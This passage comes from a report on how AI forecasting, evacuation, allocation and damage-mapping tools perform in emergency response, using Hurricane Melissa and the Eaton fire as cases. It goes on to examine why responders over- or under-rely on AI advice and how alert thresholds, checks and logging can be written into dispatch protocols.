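On an average day, a model that cut the 48-hour track error by 5% (a hypothetical figure) would improve the predicted position by less than three nautical miles, which would rarely change which counties need a warning. Large misses matter more. Cangialosi and colleagues found that a few very bad forecasts pull the center's average error above the median, so a model that prevented some of them could be more useful than its average score suggests. Officials also need a forecast that does not swing back and forth every six hours. Over three seasons, the official track forecast was steadier than the conventional models and consensus forecasts that Cangialosi and colleagues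 checked.

Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 160 knots (about 300 km/h), was the season's hardest live test. Reinhart reports in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that the center warned of a landfall at Category 5, the top of the scale, nearly three days ahead. DeepMind's track forecasts were as accurate as the official ones or slightly more accurate, and much more accurate than those of any other individual model. The official intensity forecasts were more accurate than those of all the models up to four days ahead.

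Even so, preliminary figures put the deaths at 45 in Jamaica and 43 in Haiti. The toll might have been much worse with only a day's notice, but forecast scores cannot show that. Nor do they show what Jamaican officials did with the time they had, or how much of that time they owed to AI. American officials had few chances to act on the new forecasts, because no hurricane made landfall in the United States in 2025, for the first time since 2015. Hogsett, who singles out Melissa as a success for AI, also warns against judging a tool by one storm. The hurricane evidence strongly supports the claim that AI forecasts are accurate, but it does not demonstrate that they lead to better decisions, only that this is plausible.

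### Choosing evacuation zones: the Eaton fire

A wildfire spread model uses the fire's position, the wind, the slope and the vegetation to map where the fire may be in the coming hours. Evacuation software can lay that map over zones drawn in advance and list the ones at risk. In Los Angeles County, incident commanders choose the zones, and staff of the county's Office of Emergency Management send the messages.

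The Eaton and Palisades fires of January 2025, which killed 31 people and destroyed more than 16,000 structures, give some idea of how much time better prediction could save. Los Angeles County's supervisors commissioned McChrystal Group to review the alerts. Its *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) reported "no single point of failure" but a series of weaknesses, chiefly gaps in authority and unclear processes, made worse by limited resources.

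The timing matters most in Altadena. All but one of the Eaton fire's 19 deaths occurred west of Lake Avenue, according to LAist. Los Angeles County has published McChrystal Group's account of that night, *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026). After another inquiry uncovered text messages, the reviewers corrected one passage.

| Time, 7–8 January 2025 | Event |
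|---|---|
| 6:45 p.m. | Wind grounds all aircraft, half an hour after they mobilised |
| 7:26 p.m. | Commanders direct the first evacuation orders |
| 11:23–11:32 p.m. | Field staff call and then text unified command about evacuations in the foothills |
| 12:55 a.m. | First confirmed building fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 2:18 a.m. | Field staff report by radio that the fire is moving west |
| About 3:00 a.m. | Commanders direct new orders and warnings |
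| 3:25 a.m. | Emergency management staff send the alert, which covers areas west of Lake Avenue |
| After 5:00 a.m. | The main fire front crosses Lake Avenue |

Earlier detection would have helped little with this fire, because aircraft had mobilised by about 6:15 p.m. Hillside cameras that detect smoke save time when nobody has yet noticed a fire.

Prediction might have helped between about 1:00 and 2:18 a.m. Emergency management staff received no direction to send anything from 1:12 until 3:00, because the fire department believed that every area at risk already had a warning or an order. A forecast of the wind shift, or an infrared image of new fires to the west, might have changed that belief. But the software would have had to predict fires started by embers, which the wind was carrying far ahead of the main front. A building west of Lake Avenue was burning four hours before the front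 arrived. Even a perfect forecast of the front alone would have shown west Altadena as safe until about 5:00 a.m.

Commanders had heard which way the fire was moving by 2:18, but the alert took another 67 minutes. They spent about 42 minutes evaluating areas and choosing zones, and sending the message took another 25. That sending time was typical during the January fires, when a notification took 20 to 30 minutes, according to FOX 11's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources*. A faster spread model might have shortened the discussion of zones, but it would not have reduced the time needed to send the message.

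The reviewers identified mostly organisational causes. Los Angeles County's (2025) summary of their findings lists contradictory policies on who could issue evacuation warnings and orders, platforms that did not connect with one another, unreliable mobile coverage and a 38-year-old dispatch system. The emergency management office had 37 full-time employees for the whole county. An AI forecast would have reached the same command post over the same networks, with equally unclear rules about who should act on it.

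Field staff recalled suggesting on the 11:23 p.m. call that evacuation orders be issued for the Altadena foothills all the way to La Cañada, but unified command staff did not recall hearing this. The text messages don't settle who is right, because they name only two zones, both already under orders. Commanders on such a night could lose track of a recommendation, whether it came from a colleague or a computer.

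People still disagree about whether the alert was late. It came two and a half hours after the first confirmed building fire, but more than an hour and a half before the main fire front arrived. The fire department commissioned Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026), which, LAist reported, found "no failure" to issue timely orders west of Lake Avenue. Fortune (2025) had earlier described orders that came long after people reported houses on fire. California's attorney general has opened an investigation, according to Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports*. That investigation may carry more weight with residents, because the county and its fire department chose and paid for the completed reviews of the alerts.

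The review is useful here because it measured how long a warning can take once the people in charge know about the danger. It did not test AI and supports none of the three claims about AI.

### Allocating crews

Allocation software uses the positions of crews and vehicles, requests for help, road conditions and sometimes a hazard forecast to propose assignments, such as which engine should go to which street. The incident commander or a logistics officer then accepts or changes the assignments.

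Most evidence for these tools comes from research papers, few of which describe real operations. *AI in Disaster Medicine*, an August 2026 review of health-related disaster research by Peralta, Msheik and colleagues, covers 168 studies, 33 of them on logistics, routing or resource allocation. Only two of the 168 (1.2%) tested a system prospectively, on real events as they happened. Another 13 checked a system against outside data or real cases, 31 relied on simulation, and 34 reported no validation.

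The review by Peralta and colleagues covers only part of disaster AI because it left out studies with no connection to health care. It therefore excludes hurricane forecasting and most wildfire tools, and more than a fifth of its studies concern public health and pandemics. Peralta and colleagues counted even rule-based decision support as AI, yet they found only two prospective tests. Liu, Chu and Feng (2026), in *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System*, reviewed 198 studies that cover more kinds of hazard and also found limited validation of decision algorithms.

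Simulations can also leave out the constraints that matter most during an emergency. Before the Eaton fire started, the Los Angeles sheriff's department sent deputies and patrol cars to help with the Palisades fire, then had to bring them back to Altadena. An allocation model might have recommended holding more of them in reserve if it had been designed to reward that. But the department also had more than 900 vacancies and too few patrol cars to cover every neighbourhood, shortages that an allocation model could not have fixed.

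### Assessing damage, and the 39% claim

Damage-mapping software gives each building in a satellite or drone image a damage category. Search teams can use the map to decide where to look first, and inspectors can use it to decide which streets to visit. Many models learn from xBD, a public collection of satellite images with 850,736 outlined buildings from 19 disasters. Most of the buildings are undamaged, and most of the images come from the United States and the western Pacific, so a high score on xBD is weak evidence that a model would work after an earthquake in a country such as Morocco.

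A study led by Cranfield University and published in *Scientific Reports* used xBD, but it has become known for a much larger claim. iHLS's *New Framework Enhances AI Decision-Making in Disaster Response Scenarios* reported that AI agents were 39% more accurate than human participants in simulated emergencies, though the study simulated less than that description suggests.

Each scenario consisted of five labelling tasks in sequence. The first three used tweets with photographs from disasters in 2017. Participants judged whether one tweet was informative, what kind of humanitarian information another contained, and whether a third showed severe damage. They then looked for building damage in a satellite image and in a drone image. At each step they could ask for another example for a small points penalty. None of the tasks involved issuing a warning, choosing an evacuation zone or sending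 out a crew.

The AI's classifiers gave each possible label a confidence score. A second model, trained by trial and error to earn points, then used those scores to choose a label. The 61 human participants did the tasks on a website without seeing the scores. Twelve had a professional or organisational role in disaster response, 30 were volunteers and 19 were disaster victims. The researchers recruited them all through social media and personal contacts.

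The AI was right 88% of the time and the people 63.3%, a gap of about 25 percentage points, or 39% in relative terms. Taking the classifiers' top-scoring label was right 82% of the time, so about three-quarters of the AI's advantage came from ordinary image and text classification. The decision-making framework that the study set out to test added only six points.

An answer counted as correct if it matched the dataset's label. The classifiers had learned those labels from thousands of examples, while the human participants had only a short tutorial. To simplify the tasks, the researchers also counted minor damage as major damage in satellite images but as no damage in drone images, so an experienced inspector could be marked wrong for describing a building correctly. Participants with a role in disaster response scored 65%, about the same as the victims, which suggests that the tasks made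 little use of professional judgment.

The AI's classifier found only 47% of the destroyed buildings in drone images. It was almost perfect on satellite images, which may mean that the task was too easy or that the training and test images were too alike. The researchers also report that the AI earned the maximum of 5 points in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios but averaged 1.4. These figures cannot both be right on a scale from −5 to 5.

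The study supports only the claim that trained classifiers reproduce a dataset's labels more accurately than briefly instructed people do. The people worked without the AI, so the study cannot show whether officials who have such a tool make better decisions than officials who don't. It also contains no evidence about harm.

### Why disasters resist trials

A county would need centuries to test an evacuation tool to the standard of the Swedish dispatch trial, which needed more than a thousand decisions to detect a modest improvement. Dispatchers make similar decisions every day, whereas parts of Altadena had not burned since the 1930s.

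Pooling disasters from many places would provide more cases, but it would mix very different decisions, such as evacuating a suburb at night in a windstorm and evacuating a river town with two days' notice of a flood. AI forecasting systems are also evolving quickly, as Hogsett notes, so by the time a model has a record over many storms, forecasters may be using its successor.

The deeper problem is that nobody sees what would have happened under the other decision. If a commander evacuates a neighbourhood and the fire stops short, residents remember a false alarm, even though the order may have been right on the evidence at the time. If the fire arrives and everybody survives, no record shows who would have stayed without the order. The Copenhagen researchers addressed this problem by withholding alerts at random, but few officials would agree to withhold a credible warning from half the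 towns in a fire's path.

AI tools are easier to test for some decisions than for others. In 2025 the National Hurricane Center issued 240 official Atlantic forecasts for only 13 named storms, and each forecast was on record before anyone knew the outcome. Any agency could test a flood or fire model in the same way by saving its predictions and scoring them later.

Damage mapping should be even easier to test, because a single disaster provides thousands of cases. California's fire agency inspected buildings after the Los Angeles fires, and evaluators could score a vendor's map from the first morning against those inspections. An agency could also randomly select streets for its inspectors to visit in the order the software suggests, and measure how much sooner they find destroyed homes there than on the other streets.

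For evacuation orders, the closest substitute is an exercise in which some command teams see the tool's advice and others do not. This would show whether the advice changes what teams decide and how quickly they decide, but no exercise can show how many residents would have left.

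## Why do responders ignore good AI advice or follow bad advice?

Responders tend to ignore good advice when it comes too late, when most earlier alerts were false, or when they could not easily defend acting on it. They tend to follow bad advice when they lack the time or knowledge to check it. Reducing one error can increase the other, because several common remedies change how often people follow a tool without helping them see when it is wrong.

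Researchers call rejecting correct advice under-reliance and accepting incorrect advice over-reliance. *From Text to Trust* (2025) measures each as a rate. For example, a dispatcher who rejects 8 of a tool's 80 correct recommendations and follows 15 of its 20 wrong ones has an under-reliance rate of 10% and an over-reliance rate of 75%.

Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. A dispatcher who agrees with a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake alone, so researchers can't attribute the mistake to the tool unless they know what the dispatcher would have decided without it. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports that dispatchers and software in Copenhagen missed the same patients. Automation bias can also arise when a tool gives no alert, because the dispatcher may stop looking for a cardiac arrest. The Copenhagen trial could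 not detect this because it randomised only calls that the software had flagged.

### Why good advice goes unused

People who hear many false alarms respond to later ones more slowly or not at all, a problem known as alarm fatigue and familiar from hospital monitors. It probably doesn't explain the Copenhagen result on its own, because the whole centre received only about five alerts a day. Alarm fatigue would be more likely with the Norwegian stroke model, which at its tested specificity would produce about 30 false alerts a day from Bergen's 56,000 calls a year.

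No study has investigated why the Copenhagen dispatchers gave the alerts so little attention. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* suggests poor communication and training, distrust of a tool that did not explain its alerts, and false alerts as possible causes.

Advice may also arrive after the person has decided. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* with 35 American clinicians trained in trauma care. Each clinician worked through 12 simulated cases. A recorded voice reported the patient's injuries and vital signs for about a minute and a half, and the clinician then had 30 seconds left to decide whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians had no help in three cases. In three others, a display summarised the findings as they came in, and in the remaining six it also gave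 a recommendation when the report ended. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made a quarter of them wrong.

Deciding before the advice appeared protected clinicians from bad advice but also stopped them from using good advice. In 103 of the 306 decisions for which the display had correct advice, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. Clinicians who were still on the case rarely changed their minds. They switched to the correct advice in only 15 of the 66 cases where they had first chosen a wrong answer, and to the wrong advice in 2 of the 31 cases where they had first chosen the right one.

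Clinicians made more correct decisions with the recommendations than with no help (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The summary alone brought no clear improvement. But the recommendations may not explain all of the improvement. In the cases that included them, clinicians settled on some answers before the report ended, and so before any recommendation appeared. Those answers were right 64% of the time, compared with 56% with no help. Whether the recommendation was right or wrong also made no detectable difference to clinicians' accuracy.

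People under time pressure seem to favour whichever answer comes first. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with laypeople. In one, the AI gave its prediction first, and people with less time were less likely to move far enough from it when it was wrong. In the other, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with less time were less likely to accept it. Time pressure could therefore produce automation bias or under-reliance, depending on when the advice appears.

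Workload adds to the timing problem. In the control centre of the Welsh Ambulance Service, a clinician and an allocator work 12-hour shifts, searching a list of nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day, about one every 43 seconds, for the 15 or so incidents that need a critical care team. Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, observed this work before anyone had built an AI tool for it. They warn that bad timing or unclear wording can make useful advice worthless. Most of the interactions they recorded were between the clinician and the allocator, who keep each other up to date without being asked, so the pair would often have to take in an alert while already talking.

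A display intended to reduce workload can increase it when a crew gets into trouble. *Integrating Firefighters' Individual Physical State in Enhanced Automated Respiratory Protection Monitoring* (Koenczoel, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 63 fire incident commanders directed the response to a basement fire in virtual reality. Some tracked the crew's air supply on an ordinary board, and others used an automated version that also showed how physically strained each firefighter was. The automated board lowered commanders' reported mental load when the crew completed the rescue without trouble, but raised it when the crew sent a mayday call. The automated board supplied information rather than AI advice, and the commanders had never used it before. The paper reports only their mental load, so the board's effect on their decisions is unknown.

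*Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026), a study of how dispatchers use an automatic system for assigning ambulances, found that they relied on it less as events grew more complex. This looks like under-reliance, because agencies buy such systems largely to help with complex events. But it might be good judgment if the system performs worst on the least routine events.

### Fear of blame

Officials have to justify their decisions afterwards, which is harder when they have followed a recommendation that came without reasons. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that the American emergency managers in its workshops were mostly cautious about AI, partly because they could not see how it reached its conclusions.

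Zhong and Xu ran an experiment with 322 Chinese emergency officials, published in *Risk Analysis*, that varied whether an AI's recommendation fitted the way officials reason and whether it expressed empathy. Officials were much more willing to adopt recommendations that fitted their reasoning, while empathy had a weaker effect. Zhong and Xu conclude that a familiar rationale eases officials' fear of liability because they can defend it. The experiment did not test whether officials adopted the right advice, and fitting their reasoning might have increased their adoption of bad advice just as much.

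Fear of blame can also push people to follow a tool. Some of the trauma clinicians worried that ignoring a recommendation could have legal consequences or make colleagues distrust them. One surgical resident expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency, despite having no idea how accurate it was. Whyte (2025) reports a similar reluctance in a simulated crisis, where American national security decision-makers were wary of overstepping and unwilling to be assertive when AI tools were involved. Unclear responsibilities probably make this worse. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* reports that Chinese triage nurses, who have three to five minutes per patient, had only a vague understanding of their responsibilities when AI assists them.

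### Why people accept bad advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, but the clearest measurements come from hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

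Most real errors are probably less damaging than that, because the experiment built up trust and then exploited it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's interpretation. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a larger fall of 9.6 points among students.

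Experience appears to make people better at judging AI advice, not just more sceptical of it. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* measured how often a supposed AI misled doctors and students diagnosing ear infections, and how often they kept a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. Both errors were most common among students and least common among doctors with at least 11 years' experience. In dispatch centres, the less highly trained staff whom a good tool might help most may also be misled most often by its mistakes.

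Whether these findings carry over to emergency response depends on how easily a responder can check the advice. A radiologist can look at the image again, but a dispatcher cannot examine the patient and a county official cannot rerun a wildfire forecast. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that automation bias grows as an output becomes harder to verify, which suggests that emergency work could be more vulnerable than radiology. Automation bias also requires trust in the tool, so it seems a smaller danger with Copenhagen's mostly false alerts than with the Swedish risk scores, which dispatchers followed in four out of five decisions.

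Individuals also differ in how much information they accept, even without AI. *Situation awareness and habitual or resting bias* (Catherwood, 2022) describes 19 fire incident commanders managing complex simulated incidents. Some accepted too little information and missed things, while others accepted too much and made false alarms. One commander might well rely too little on an AI tool while another relies too much on the same tool.

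### How a person with a tool can do worse than the tool alone

A person using a tool makes better decisions than the tool alone only if they can tell its good advice from its bad. In an invented example, a dispatcher makes 100 yes-or-no decisions about whether a patient needs an ambulance at once. The tool alone would get 80 right, and the dispatcher alone 65. When the dispatcher uses the tool, the dispatcher makes the final decision and overrides the tool 20 times.

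| | Dispatcher cannot tell good advice from bad | Dispatcher can partly tell |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice overridden | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 4 | 12 |
| Right decisions | 80 − 16 + 4 = 68 | 80 − 8 + 12 = 84 |

A dispatcher who cannot tell correct advice from wrong advice overrides both at the same rate, in this example one time in five. Because the tool is usually right, most of those overrides turn a right decision into a wrong one. The result is 68 correct decisions out of 100, slightly better than the dispatcher alone and much worse than the tool alone. For yes-or-no decisions, the dispatcher and tool together are more accurate than the tool alone only when more than half of the overrides are correct. With more than two options, improving on the tool is harder because the dispatcher must both reject the wrong answer and pick the right one.

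The Swedish dispatch trial fits the left-hand column. Dispatchers did better with the scores than without them, but would probably have done better still by always following the model. An agency that compared only dispatchers' results with and without the tool would correctly count it as a success, but would not see that overrides had probably reduced the benefit.

The pattern is common well beyond dispatch. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and combine results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Those comparisons are a small and perhaps unusual subset, and the tasks varied widely.

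Whether the person or the AI is better at the task seems to matter a great deal. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis by the same team of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People working with AI did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when the person was the more skilled of the two, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was more skilled. In one task reported by *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with the AI 69%. People who are bad at a task are probably also bad at judging the AI's answers to it.

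None of this shows that an agency should remove the dispatcher. Accuracy scores weight all mistakes equally, although missing a cardiac arrest is far worse than sending an unnecessary ambulance. A dispatcher can also consider facts the model never receives, as the Swedish dispatchers did for patients lying outdoors in the cold.

### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

**Explanations** sometimes improve decisions and sometimes only make people more trusting. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists assessed 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's advice as a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points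 over working alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The bare diagnosis and the list did not clearly improve it.

When the list's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists chose it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 25% to 31% with the other two formats. They may have trusted the list more because its five options suggested careful thought.

Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason also raised its own diagnostic accuracy to 80%, from 75% for the bare answer. Readers of the reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this, but not when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format. That restriction also removed the cases where the format was likely to matter most.

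Other results are less encouraging. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong. People were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. *From Text to Trust* found that analysis written by a language model made no significant difference to accuracy, under-reliance or over-reliance. Vaccaro and colleagues did find larger gains from AI that explained itself, but studies with explanations may differ in many ways from studies without them.

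Dispatchers don't have time to read long explanations. GPT-4's step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, or about 45 seconds of reading, while Copenhagen's dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest about 20 seconds after the alert. They might have time to read a few of the caller's words, such as "not breathing properly", displayed beside the warning. An official deciding whether to order an evacuation could read a page, but nobody has shown that this would improve the decision.

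**Confidence scores.** A confidence score can improve decisions if it warns people about the cases where the advice is wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in using AI assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the signals together, so it cannot show which of them helped. Warnings are probably also less valuable in ordinary use than in a trial where half the advice is wrong.

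The Swedish dispatchers hardly used their red and orange confidence markings, perhaps because both colours identified a patient and neither was a warning to be careful.

### Do deciding first and slowing down help?

**Recording their own judgment first** makes people less likely to accept the AI's advice, even when it is right. Mastrianni and colleagues found this pattern in earlier research on interfaces that require a provisional decision. Users also tended to consider those interfaces less useful. In another experiment they describe, participants under time pressure were about equally accurate whether the advice came before or after their own decision, but they were faster when it came before. That favours immediate advice for urgent calls, although the participants were not emergency professionals.

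An advance judgment also records what the person would have done without the tool, so an agency can tell whether the tool caused a mistake or the person would have made it anyway.

**Slowing the user down.** Interfaces can also delay the advice, require a pause or ask the user to reflect. Delays, like provisional decisions, have reduced acceptance of both good and bad advice. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions encouraged users to think more critically, but users still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. Showing users the AI's confidence worked better, helping them follow the AI when it was right and resist it when it was wrong.

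The harm from a pause depends on the decision. Half a minute is a long delay for a caller whose husband has stopped breathing. Commanders at the Eaton fire spent about 42 minutes evaluating areas and choosing zones, so a 30-second check of the forecast against field reports would have added little time. No one has tested whether such a check would improve an evacuation decision.

**Dividing the work.** An agency can also give people and AI tools different judgments to make. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this comparison was also exploratory. In Wales, Wilson and colleagues concluded that AI was most promising in the first of three decision steps, where staff start sorting calls. A tool there could draw attention to a call that the two staff members had not yet reached, before either had formed an opinion to defend.

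## How is an AI recommendation written into an emergency protocol?

To write an AI recommendation into a protocol, an agency decides in advance who may act on it, what to check before acting, how likely the emergency must be before the tool raises an alert, and what everyone does when the software stops working. Otherwise, dispatchers and commanders have to decide these things during the emergency, and two people on the same shift may decide differently.

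American dispatch centres do not yet have a standard to copy. APCO International, which represents dispatch professionals, announced in October 2025 that it would write one and then formed a working group to do so (*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*). NASEMSO, the association of state officials who oversee ambulance services, tells agencies in *Artificial Intelligence Use In EMS* (2025) to write their own protocols for how and when staff may use AI, but its guidance deals mainly with patient records.

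### Naming the decision and who makes it

A usable protocol entry names one decision and one trigger, such as whether to send the cardiac arrest response when the tool flags a probable arrest. An instruction like "Use AI to support triage" is too vague to serve as a protocol, because nobody could tell afterwards whether a dispatcher had followed it.

OPCD, the district that runs New Orleans's 911 centre, has used an AI agent for repeat reports of car crashes since autumn 2023. *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (OPCD, 2026) sets out an unusually precise rule for its use. The agent answers a 911 call only when all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that responders already know about. It asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash, and any reply other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. Callers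 who answer "yes" hear that they may hang up unless they were in the crash or have something to add. Government Technology reported that, according to the chief technology officer of Carbyne, which makes the software, one rush-hour accident could bring hundreds of calls and leave somebody reporting a heart attack at the back of the queue.

Because the rule is precise, its weak points are easy to find. A caller who has seen a second crash a hundred metres from the first may still say "yes". A caller who says "no" still has to wait, because the agent answers only when no operator is free. Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026), however, describes the transfer as immediate. Tyler (2026), in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*, raises the risk that speech recognition will fail on strong accents. OPCD says its compliance team audits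 the calls heavily, but its explanation includes no error rate.

The protocol must also send the output to somebody who already has the authority to act on it. Otherwise someone has to pass the recommendation on, and it can get lost, as may have happened during the Eaton fire. It is safer to name a role than a person, and to name a deputy for when whoever holds that role is asleep or on another call.

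### Setting the alert threshold

The right probability threshold for raising an alert or sending help depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let *c* be the cost of a needless response, *m* the cost of missing a real case, and *p* the probability that this case is real. Responding wastes *c* with probability 1 − *p*, and not responding loses *m* with probability *p*. Responding is the better choice when the second expected loss is larger:

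*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which rearranges to *p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *m*)

The probability threshold for responding depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a needless response. If missing a cardiac arrest is 99 times as bad as sending an ambulance needlessly, the service should respond whenever the probability of cardiac arrest is above 1%. The value *m* includes only the harm that a response could have prevented, which is less than the whole harm of a cardiac arrest because many patients die even when help comes quickly.

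In Copenhagen, Blomberg and colleagues compared 1,519 extra ambulances with 54 extra cardiac arrests recognised, a ratio of about 28 to 1. On those figures, acting on every alert is worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending an ambulance unnecessarily. This corresponds to a probability threshold of 1 ÷ 29, or 3.4%. The more consistent count of 83 extra arrests lowers the ratio to about 18 to 1 and raises the threshold to about 5%.

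Neither ratio follows from the tool's positive predictive value. About 18% of the alerts were real, or one for every 4.6 false alerts, which looks much better than 28 to 1. But dispatchers recognised most of those arrests without help, so only the rest should be credited to the alerts. Roughly two-thirds of the 4,283 false alerts in the trial also led to no extra response, because the patients had received the full cardiac arrest response anyway. An agency should therefore count only the responses that the tool would change.

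Averages can also hide a badly placed threshold. Suppose a tool raises 1,000 alerts on cases that staff would otherwise miss. The 500 with the highest scores include 150 real emergencies, and the other 500 include only 10. Overall, there are about five false alerts for each real one, well within the limit of a service willing to accept 28. But the lower half has 49 false alerts for each real one, so the service should raise the threshold enough to remove most of those alerts. Copenhagen's ratio of 28 to 1 is also an average. The ratio was probably worse for alerts just above the threshold, but the published totals do not show by how much.

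The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, and the same score may correspond to a different probability in another city or after a software update. The consequences of a needless response also change from hour to hour. Sending the last free ambulance may delay help for somebody else, so a service might keep a second, higher threshold for its busiest hours and specify which supervisor may switch to it.

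Deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm is a value judgment, and the vendor's default setting already reflects one. For medical calls, the physician who approves the dispatch script is better placed than the vendor to make that judgment. For evacuations, the officials who will have to defend the order should make it, and *c* must include the harm a needless evacuation would do to people such as nursing home residents moved at night.

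An action that takes less time or fewer resources justifies a lower probability threshold. Asking the caller one more question takes a few seconds, so a tool could prompt the question at a probability far too low to justify sending an ambulance.

### What to check, and for how long

A check is worthwhile only if it could change the decision and takes less time than the alert saves. Copenhagen's alerts came about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest, so a 30-second check would have taken longer than the time saved on every call where the dispatcher would have recognised the arrest without the alert. That leaves time for perhaps one question. A protocol could have the dispatcher ask how the patient is breathing now, then treat the case as a cardiac arrest unless the answer clearly rules one out within ten seconds.

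During an evacuation, staff have only minutes to check a recommendation, and the best checks concern facts the software may lack. For a wildfire forecast, they could check how old the wind data are and whether embers have started fires ahead of the main front, as happened in Altadena. Much of what people in an operations centre know never reaches any software. Barr, Lesperance and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research*, a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, that emergency management data often exist as paper notes, sticky notes or conversations. If the only record of a blocked road is a sticky note, the tool may recommend that road as an evacuation route.

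The protocol also has to state what happens if nobody responds to a recommendation in time. The sensible default for an ambulance is to send it, because the crew can turn back. An evacuation order is much harder to reverse, so an unanswered recommendation to evacuate should go to a more senior person rather than lapse or take effect automatically.

### Accepting, overriding and escalating

Copenhagen's dispatchers could accept an alert or ignore it. "Ignore" doesn't distinguish a dispatcher who judged the alert to be false from one who never noticed it. Requiring a single tap to accept or reject each alert would separate the two, but it would give dispatchers one more thing to do during the call.

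Escalation, or passing the decision to someone more senior, suits cases where the person and the tool disagree about something serious. It need not apply equally in both directions. A dispatcher who wants to send more help than the tool suggests could simply send it, while one who wants to send less after a life-threatening alert could be required to get a second opinion from a supervisor or physician. This guards against sending too little help, which is the worse mistake, but it will soon exhaust the supervisor if most alerts are false. At Copenhagen's rate, dispatchers would see about eleven alerts a day if none were hidden for a trial, and about nine of those would be false. One supervisor could manage that, but a centre with a hundred alerts a day would have to reserve the second opinion for the highest scores.

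### What to record, and what to put in the contract

The record should let a stranger reconstruct what the tool showed, what the person did and what turned out to be true.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Score, recommendation and exact time, including scores below the threshold | Reveals missed cases as well as false alerts |
| Software version and threshold in force | Errors often follow a change in one of them |
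| What the screen showed | The user may have seen less than the system calculated |
| The person's own judgment, if made before the advice | Separates the tool's influence from an error the person would have made anyway |
| Accepted, changed, overridden or unanswered, with the time | Shows delay and non-use |
| Reason, from a short list | Explains patterns that timings cannot |
| Outcome, from hospital, registry or inspection records | Without it, the agency can measure agreement but not accuracy |

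NASEMSO asks for a log of every suggestion and of what the clinician accepted or edited. Blomberg and colleagues logged when each alert appeared, whether or not the dispatcher heeded it. These records were enough to show that the alerts changed little, but not to explain why.

Many agencies would require a reason only when somebody overrides the tool. That makes agreeing easier, so it may produce the automation bias the record is meant to detect. A fairer rule would require reasons for a random sample of acceptances too, and let staff enter them after the call. The record will also matter in any later inquiry, so staff have a further interest in including their side of the decision.

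The agency can do little of this unless the contract provides for it. It needs the right to run the tool on live data with the output hidden, to see raw scores as well as alerts, to set the threshold itself, and to export the logs in a usable format even after the contract ends. It also needs notice of updates and the right to postpone them until it has repeated its tests. If the tool is an add-on, these terms should cover the parent product too. Jensen and colleagues warn that a change to the parent product's price or design affects the add-on, however well the add-on has worked.

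A small agency may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, but a state or a group of counties could negotiate them once for all its agencies.

### What to do when the tool fails

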